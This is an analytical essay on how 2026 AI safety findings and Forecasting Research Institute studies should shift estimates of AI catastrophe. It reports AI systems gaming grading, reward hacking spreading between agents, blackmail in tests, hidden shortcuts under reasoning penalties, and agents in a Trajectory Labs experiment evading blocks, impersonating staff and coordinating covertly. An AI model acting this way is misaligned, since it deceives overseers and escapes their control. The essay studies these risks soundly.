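P(accident or misuse) = P(accident) + P(misuse) − P(both) = 7% + 7% − 6% = 8%.

A panel with one expert on accidents and another on misuse would hear two correct reports of rising risk, but it would be wrong to conclude that catastrophe had become more likely overall. The panel would also be wrong to relax completely, since the chance of suffering both catastrophes has tripled.

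### Which way recent findings point

The table applies this way of thinking to results published in 2026. It assumes the three pathways of the first example.

| Finding | Power-seeking | Accidents | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures are more erratic when models reason for longer | Down | Up | Slightly down |
| A model did not sabotage safety monitoring when tempted | Slightly down | Little change | Little change |
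| The same model occasionally tried to game its grading | Slightly up | Up | Little change |
| Cheating spreads from one AI agent to others | Unclear | Up | Slightly up |
| Models broke into a well-defended simulated network | Up | Slightly up | Up |

Every direction in the table is a judgement, because the experiments measured only what models did in particular conditions.

### Erratic failures and steady aims

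The finding in the first example is a simplified version of a real one. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. They usually gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Bathroom scales have bias if they always show two kilos too many, and variance if they show a different weight each time you step on them. Hägele and his co-authors call variance's share of the error *error-incoherence*. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistakes and 1 if its mistakes have no pattern.

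Researchers tested models including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors were, even when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The effect of a model's size was less clear. In one family of models, the larger ones were more consistent on easy questions and tended to be less consistent on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy.

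In a toy experiment, Hägele and colleagues also trained networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curve. As the networks grew, their bias shrank faster than their variance, as if they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to aim for it consistently. The researchers expect future AI systems to sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but to be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

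Hägele and his co-authors' results are good evidence that current models' mistakes on long tasks are often inconsistent. They are weaker evidence that power-seeking is less likely, for a reason the researchers give themselves. All their main tasks had a clear right answer, so there was little difference between what they measured and what people wanted. Real training often rewards something slightly different from what its designers intended. The researchers worry that, in such cases, this difference would cause most of the errors of very capable models, because other kinds of error would shrink towards zero. Those models would then consistently pursue the wrong goal, which is what people who fear a takeover expect.

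Error-incoherence is also the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when variance falls. If a better model cuts its squared bias from 0.20 to 0.02 and its variance from 0.20 to 0.08, its error-incoherence rises from 50% to 80%, although it makes far fewer mistakes of either kind.

Variation between attempts also does not imply aimlessness within an attempt. A model that blackmails an employee in half its trials, as some did in Anthropic's agentic misalignment study, has high variance across trials. It may still form a plan and carry it out competently in each trial where it uses blackmail, and a takeover would need only one successful attempt.

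These doubts all concern the 0.2 in the first example, the probability of erratic failures if power-seeking is the real danger. If today's models can be erratic and their successors can still seek power, 0.45 may be more reasonable. The probability of power-seeking then falls only from 4% to 3.6%, accidents still rise to 4.8%, and the total probability of catastrophe rises from 10% to 10.7%. So even after a large change in this estimate, the finding still supports accidents, but it no longer makes catastrophe less likely.

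### Tests that tempt a model to misbehave

A more direct way to look for hostile aims is to give a model a chance to act on them. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes how researchers at Google DeepMind do this with honeypots, a computer security term for systems set up to attract attackers. The model gets a programming task in the code that the company's own safety researchers use, and the task offers an opportunity to weaken a safeguard, such as a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. A model that is just doing its job has no reason to take that opportunity.

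Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, reported that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it. This result counts against a power-seeking catastrophe, but how much depends on how likely Argon would be to pass if one were coming. A power-seeking model might recognise the test and behave well, or the danger might come only from later models, in which case Argon would pass anyway. Suppose we therefore give a clean result a probability of 0.8 if a power-seeking catastrophe is coming and 0.95 otherwise. The probability of such a catastrophe then falls from 4% to 3.4%, and P(doom) from 10% to 9.4%.

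The UK's AI Security Institute gives similar warnings about its own sabotage tests, because models may notice they are being evaluated and the institute can try only a limited number of scenarios. Its results also differ between models, so finding no sabotage in one model is weak evidence about the next. Among Anthropic's models, Mythos Preview continued sabotage that was already under way about twice as often as Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 did not seem to have the problem.

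Dragan and Popa also reported that Argon, in rare cases during training, tried to game its grading. This is the kind of consistent error that Hägele and his co-authors worried about, because a model that does this is steadily pursuing the reward instead of the task. The finding most directly supports the accident route to catastrophe. A system that gets good marks without doing its work properly may cause serious harm when people rely on that work, even if it does not seek power. The finding also slightly supports the power-seeking route, since it shows that training can produce aims the designers did not choose. But gaming is common among models of every kind, and we would expect some of it even if AI never causes a catastrophe.

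### Failures that spread

Most safety tests examine one model at a time. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied what happens when AI agents can see one another's work. In 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, he gave them programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. He told the agents not to write code just to satisfy that test and to report any task they could not complete.

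Agents working alone broke the rule 7% of the time in the first experiment. In teams, 94% of agents broke it after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

The figures of 94% and 4% are likelihoods in the statistical sense. If all you know about an agent is that it cheated, the odds that it had seen an accepted cheat, rather than only honest work, rise by a factor of about 24. Few findings about AI risk allow such a clean comparison, but this one is between two hypotheses about why agents cheat at programming, and it does not carry over to hypotheses about catastrophe.

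The study adds to the case for accidents by giving a reason to think that AI failures will come in clusters. Suppose a company runs 100 agents, each with a 2% chance of a serious failure on any day. If they fail independently, at least one fails on 87% of days, but 20 or more will practically never fail on the same day. If they copy each other perfectly, all of them fail together on 2% of days and none fail on the rest. The risk for each agent is the same in both cases. Copying makes days with some failure much rarer, as in Salmon's tournament, but it also makes possible a disaster that the company could not contain.

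Vaid saw clusters of cheating agents in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours. He planted one agent that always cheated. Three rounds after its cheating first affected others, the share of cheaters had grown from 11% to 30%. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Copying also matters for misuse, because someone who wanted to corrupt a large group of agents might need to plant only one bad example. Its bearing on power-seeking is hard to judge. Takeover stories often involve many copies of an AI system working together against people, and the study shows that agents readily adopt each other's violations. But these agents were trying to finish their assigned work, and many explained their cheating by noting that the system had accepted it before, which can be read as obedience to what looked like the local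 rules.

Several of Vaid's results are reassuring. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so capable agents do not inevitably copy cheating. Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came before the system accepted a cheat. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. When the 256-agent networks moved on to a new problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Vaid also points out that he planted the first cheat in most experiments and that all the tasks involved programming.

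His study is a reason to put less weight on a clean honeypot result, because a model that behaves well alone may behave differently once it sees others misbehave and get away with it. He did not test Gemini models, so the study is not direct evidence about Argon.

### The ability to do harm

A catastrophe through misuse or power-seeking requires AI systems that can do great damage. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AI Security Institute, 2026), published in December, reports results on one such ability, attacking computer networks. According to the report, the institute's new test network, Zero Energy, had no deliberately planted way in, unlike its earlier ones. The institute spent five months building and securing the network, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

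OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and its predecessor GPT-6 Astra on all 11 it finished. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours and cost $168. The institute's chief executive wrote that they had expected the range to hold for a lot longer.

Anyone who expected the result should barely change their P(doom), but the institute's staff have more reason to change theirs. Suppose the result has a probability of 0.6 on each of the three pathways and 0.4 if no catastrophe is coming. The second figure is lower because the futures without a catastrophe include some in which AI progress stalls. The result then makes all three pathways more probable and raises P(doom) from 10% to 14.3%.

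Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the conditions that made the task easier. The testers had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. A criminal using the public version would have to get past the safeguards, so the result overstates what most criminals can do today. It is stronger evidence about an AI system acting for itself, which might not be held back by safeguards meant for customers' requests. Such a system would still have to deal with defenders.

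However, the test does not show whether a model would try to break into anything without being told to, because the testers had told it to. Anyone who thinks a takeover is unlikely because AI systems will have no aims of their own that would lead them to do this can accept the result in full and change their estimate very little. The result is more directly relevant to misuse, since many people want to break into networks. But the same ability also lets a company search its own systems for weaknesses and repair them before an attacker finds them, and a test without defenders cannot show whether attackers or defenders gain more.

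### Incidents as warnings

The year's loss-of-control incidents show that AI systems do misbehave in the real world, which raises P(doom). But they also suggest that danger will become visible early enough for people to respond, which lowers it.

IT之家's *谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an experiment by Trajectory Labs, an AI safety research company. The researchers asked agents based on Gemini 4 Argon for the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and told them never to give up. About 40 agents began probing the real website of Epoch AI, the research institute behind the problem set, for passwords and test records. Epoch set up a hotline for the agents to write to its staff. Within three hours the agents had sent 487 messages, and in some of them they posed as Epoch employees.

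Trajectory Labs then moved the experiment to a copy of the website. Some agents identified it as a copy, looked up the real site's address and went back to the real site. When the researchers blocked one route, agents found another. The agents also used a store of software packages as a message board to share ways around the restrictions.

This incident fits badly with the idea that AI failures are mostly erratic, because dozens of agents kept working towards the same goal for hours and adapted whenever someone stopped them. It fits quite well with Vaid's finding that agents pick up violations from each other. It is weaker evidence of power-seeking than it looks, because the researchers had given the agents both the goal and the order never to give up. An agent with no aims of its own but too much determination to finish its task might have done the same, and such an agent could still cause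 a terrible accident.

However, Epoch itself detected the unusual activity, and nobody was seriously hurt. An example with invented numbers shows how such an incident can make AI look more dangerous but catastrophe less likely. Suppose there are three possibilities: AI is dangerous in a way that gives early warning, dangerous in a way that does not, or not dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe.

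| | Before | Chance of catastrophe | Probability of such incidents | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, with early warning | 20% | 10% | 0.9 | 56% |
| Dangerous, without warning | 20% | 40% | 0.1 | 6% |
| Not dangerous | 60% | 0% | 0.2 | 38% |

The incidents raise the probability that AI is dangerous from 40% to about 63%. But P(doom) falls from 10% to 8.1%, because any danger is now probably the kind that people have a good chance of dealing with.

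The blogger who raised his P(doom) to 17.42% took the year's incidents as evidence for some routes to catastrophe and against others. He saw agents' hacking and secret messages as weak evidence that more intelligent systems will not automatically be good. But he also became more optimistic that people will spot a misaligned system and stop it, because he now thinks the danger will probably grow gradually instead of appearing all at once. He noted that AI companies and governments had started to respond, and that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement calling for the government to help control the pace of development. Before any adjustment for other forecasters' views, his estimate of the chance of coming close to doom and pulling back rose from about 7% to 15%. His estimate of the chance of doom also rose slightly, and his estimate of the chance of avoiding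 it by a wide margin fell from 55% to 43%.

People who are more worried reply that early warnings may reveal little about more capable systems. The agents that attacked Epoch's website made thousands of requests and told clumsy lies. A system that understood its situation better, and had something to gain by waiting, would give no such sign. This is a version of Soares's point that lessons from weak systems may not hold for the first system strong enough to take over. On this view, the incidents show that the problem is real, but not that the worst cases will be visible.

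Google's experience gives the reply some support. In one training run, the company accidentally applied a penalty, meant to discourage shortcuts, to a model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa reported that shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone judging the training by what the model wrote would have thought the problem was going away. If developers respond to each warning by training away its visible signs, a year with fewer incidents could mean that systems have become safer or that their problems have become harder to detect.

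In the invented example, the dispute is about the 10% chance of catastrophe when there is early warning. If warnings help less and the chance is 30%, P(doom) starts at 14% and the incidents raise it to 19.4%. The two effects balance when the chance is about 15%. People who agree that the incidents happened, were serious and are typical of dangerous AI can therefore still disagree about whether they should raise or lower P(doom).

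How companies respond to a warning is separate evidence from the warning itself, and may be better. If they change how they train and contain their systems, and independent tests on new kinds of task show an improvement, that would support a lower estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Repeated incidents with the same cause would be a reason to doubt that estimate.

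## What forecasting studies show about levels and changes

Whether a year of incidents should raise or lower P(doom) depends partly on what people expected beforehand, which few of them wrote down. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked forecasters to record their probability of an AI catastrophe, and what that probability would be if a particular event happened. The first answer is a level, and the difference between the two answers is a change.

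### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute ran an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the eight-week project, which had 22 participants. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Participants argued online and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

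Sceptical and concerned participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk had started to get from politicians and the public after OpenAI released GPT-4.

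Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each camp could state the other's best arguments much as the other camp did. The strict definition explains only a little of it, since the medians were still 1% and 32% when the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years.

Timing explains more of the disagreement. Both camps put the chance at about 90% that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. They also gave similar probabilities (30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned) of at least one of several very bad outcomes in the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

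The camps also started from different priors. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while concerned participants thought of the large mammals that died out after humans arrived. The institute picked the participants because they disagreed, so the 20-point gap doesn't show how divided experts are in general.

### What each camp said would move it

Participants and researchers proposed about 250 events that might change people's minds by 2030, and the participants made forecasts about the most promising. The table gives each group's medians for six of them. Before the participants considered any of these events, the median P(doom) was 0.1% for the sceptics and 25% for the concerned.

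| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of the event | Sceptics: P(doom) if it happens | Concerned: chance of the event | Concerned: P(doom) if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1.0% | 25% | 25% |
| AI kills large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events | 0.25% | 1.3% | 5% | 17% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction by AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1.0% | 30% | 28% |
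| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their P(doom) | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| Major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |

The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but would respond to a demonstration. If an evaluator found the dangerous abilities in the first row, their P(doom) would rise tenfold, though only to 1%. The concerned group's median would stay at 25%. Some concerned participants thought the finding would mean danger was coming sooner, while others thought it would show that people were testing AI well enough to catch such abilities. Solving alignment would lower the concerned group's P(doom) more than anything else in the table, but would not change the sceptics' P(doom).

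The second row is the strangest, because the median concerned participant would become less worried after AI had twice killed large numbers of people. Participants may have expected these disasters to provoke a strong response. But when they spent about ten minutes on a similar question instead of an hour, the concerned median rose to 37%. Medians of 11 people on questions this hard are not very stable.

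For each camp, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Deferring to the five alignment researchers (Christiano, Shah, Soares, Nanda and Richard Ngo) can be sensible, since they would presumably halve their estimates only after learning something important. But an announcement that they had done so would change one camp's estimates a lot and the other's hardly at all.

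### The same evidence can widen the gap

Suppose both camps accept a new finding and agree that it is ten times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if none is. They would update from their final medians as follows.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.12% | 20% |
| Posterior | 1.2% | 71% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 1.1 | 51 |
| Posterior / prior | 9.9 | 3.6 |
| Likelihood ratio | 10 | 10 |

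The finding confirms catastrophe incrementally for both groups, but with a threshold of one half, it confirms catastrophe absolutely only for the concerned group. The gap between the groups' probabilities grows from about 20 percentage points to about 70, although neither group has made a mistake or rejected the other's evidence. Raising the sceptics to 20%, where the concerned group started, would take a likelihood ratio of about 208.

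The question about METR's finding was the best the researchers found for bringing the camps together, but the answer would not bring them much closer. The researchers illustrate this with the pair of opponents for whom the question had the median effect, a sceptic they call Blake, whose forecast was 0.2%, and a concerned participant they call Yael, whose forecast was 22.9%. If METR found the abilities, Blake's forecast would rise to 0.22% and Yael's to 30.5%, widening the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 30. If METR did not find them, Yael's forecast would fall to 19.4% and the gap would narrow to about 19 points.

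Rosenberg and colleagues combined Blake's and Yael's estimates of how likely the finding was (15% and 31.5%) into one of about 22%. Using that estimate, they expected the answer to the question to narrow the 22.7-point gap between the pair by about 1.2 points. They got this number by calculating a reduction of 5.35% on a logarithmic scale and applying it to the gap in percentage points. Averaging the two possible gaps directly gives a reduction of about 1.0 point.

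Even that point comes from Blake thinking the alarming result less likely than Yael does, not from any agreement about what the finding would mean. Weighted by Yael's own probabilities for the two results, Yael's average forecast after the answer is still 22.9%, as it must be for anyone whose probabilities are consistent. The expected gap shrinks because the combined figure gives more weight to the reassuring result than Yael does. The most likely way for the camps to move closer is for 2030 to arrive with METR having found nothing.

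### Value of information

The institute needed a way to compare questions before anyone knew the answers. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, define the *value of information* of a question as the amount by which a person expects the answer to change their probability distribution. Let p be the person's P(doom) now and q their P(doom) after a particular answer. The size of the change is

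D = q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log[(1 − q) / (1 − p)],

which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a yes-or-no question,

value of information = P(yes) × D for "yes" + P(no) × D for "no".

The most informative possible question is whether the catastrophe will happen. Its value equals the person's total uncertainty about the catastrophe, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), and the researchers express the value of every other question as a percentage of that maximum.

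In the earlier example, someone at 5% awaits a safety test that has a 20% chance of taking them to 17% and an 80% chance of taking them to 2%. With logarithms to base 10, D is 0.0417 for the alarming result and 0.0053 for the reassuring one, so the value of information is

0.20 × 0.0417 + 0.80 × 0.0053 = 0.0126.

The maximum for someone at 5% is 0.0862. The test is therefore worth about 15% as much to this person as learning whether the catastrophe will happen.

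The measures d, r and l apply to evidence that has already arrived, and their sign shows whether it supports the hypothesis or counts against it. Value of information measures how useful it would be to answer a question that is still open. It is never negative and doesn't show a direction, since a question can be valuable because a reassuring answer would greatly lower the probability of catastrophe. It is related to r because the two logarithms in D are the values of r for catastrophe and for no catastrophe. D averages them, weighted by the probabilities the person would have after learning the answer.

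An event can therefore be strong evidence if it happens and still make a poor forecasting question. Two increasingly deadly AI disasters would multiply the median sceptic's odds by about 13, but the sceptics thought this so unlikely that they expected to learn almost nothing from waiting to see. Such disasters would still be worth watching for as alarm signals, but someone choosing which research to fund might prefer a question with a less predictable answer.

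### Better questions, small samples

McCaslin and colleagues used this measure to test a way of finding good questions. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, asking each for plausible events that would greatly change their probability of extinction by AI. In a *conditional tree*, the person names such an event for an early date, supposes that it has happened, and then names another for a later date. The researchers turned the responses into 75 forecasting questions and had eight superforecasters estimate how the answer to each would affect their own P(doom). They defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people being left alive at some time before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause.

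They then compared 13 of these questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times more informative (p = 0.025). Among those due between 2050 and 2070, the interview questions were 11 times more informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The scores were low despite the ninefold difference. The best question overall asked whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and meet with an ineffectual response, and it scored 6.3% of the maximum. The best platform question, about whether OpenAI would solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, scored 0.28%. Even learning the answer to the best question would leave most of a forecaster's uncertainty in place.

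The popular questions were also easy to beat, because platforms don't choose questions for their relevance to extinction. The exact factor of nine is unreliable because it comes from only eight people making quick forecasts about remote and improbable events. The result is still good evidence that the most popular AI questions are not the ones that would most change sceptical forecasters' minds about extinction.

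### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute also regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results of the round held between 19 May and 10 June. The survey defined an AI catastrophe as AI directly causing the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Respondents considered a slow-progress scenario for 2030, in which AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

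| Catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress | Difference, in percentage points | Rapid / slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.92 | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 4 | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 8 | 5 |

The ratio is largest for 2030 and the difference is largest for 2100, so either date could be reported as the one where the pace of progress matters most. The risk by 2100 is 10% with rapid progress, which is five times the risk with slow progress but still well below 50%.

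The fivefold rise compares forecasts under two hypothetical scenarios, and nobody today is certain that progress will be slow. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave 5% for 2100 without assuming either scenario. An expert whose forecasts matched these medians would go from 5% to 10% on learning that progress would be rapid, a likelihood ratio of about 2.1. The comparison between scenarios also doesn't isolate the effect of speed, because a world with rapid progress might differ from a slow one in other ways, such as how strictly governments regulate AI.

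The median expert put the probability of a catastrophe of this size from *any* cause by 2100 at 15% assuming rapid progress, and at 10% without assuming a scenario. If one person held all these medians, learning that progress would be rapid would raise their total probability by five percentage points, and AI would account for the whole increase.

The same experts gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. One newspaper could therefore accurately report that experts expect an AI disaster, and another that they give an AI catastrophe by 2050 a 2% chance.

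A disaster that killed at least 50 people would be only modest evidence for a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity. Any event that met the larger threshold would also meet the smaller one. Suppose an expert gives the larger catastrophe a 2% probability and the smaller disaster 62%. If they learned only that the smaller threshold would be met by 2050, their probability of the larger catastrophe would rise to 2 / 62, or 3.2%. Learning that the smaller disaster happened next year, or how it happened, could change their probability more.

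These are still the panel's latest forecasts of catastrophe, because the next round, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, was about AI's benefits. AIRO, the institute's group of AI forecasters, gave higher figures in September, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The institute updates AIRO's forecasts regularly, so they can differ from those Harford reported. The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. When each model assumed faster AI progress over the next six months than it had rated most likely, the group's forecast for 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take it from 0.47% to only about 0.67%.

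### How good are the forecasters?

In a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the 2023 study, one reader suggested that the concerned group relied on long theoretical arguments because anyone predicting a break with the past has to, since the historical record favours the other side. Another reader thought this was probably right, but said that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong. This reader considered it a very strong sign that such an argument isn't good enough if it cannot persuade intelligent people chosen for their record of prediction.

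How much the sceptics' verdict should count depends on how well superforecasters predict AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a larger tournament with 169 participants. By mid-2025, 38 of its questions had answers, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred on four benchmarks, and experts gave 24.6%. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability to an AI achieving a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%.

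If we divide the experts' probability by the superforecasters' for each of the four benchmarks and multiply the ratios, we get a factor of about 65 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. But a single mistaken assumption about the pace of AI could have caused all four misses. The right factor would then be much closer to the ratio for one benchmark, which is between two and four.

This evidence of AI progress bears on catastrophe only for some sceptics. Those who thought AI would become dangerous only after 2100 have a good reason to raise their estimates. Those who thought it would be very hard to kill everyone, however capable AI became, have much less reason to do so. In the 2023 study, the median sceptic gave AI a 20% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030 and expected hardly any change in P(doom) if it did. AI systems have since solved many such problems, but a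 sceptic can be astonished by this and, without inconsistency, keep P(doom) at 0.12%.

No forecaster has a track record on questions like P(doom). Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that most research on the accuracy of such judgements covers forecasts of up to two years, and their question had 77 years to run. The conditional forecasts are also difficult because they are partly predictions about the forecaster's own future opinions. AI forecasters may have the same difficulty. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but lists conditional forecasting among the remaining challenges. Most of the questions from the 2023 study will have answers by the end of 2030, and researchers can then check whether the participants changed their minds by as much as they had predicted.
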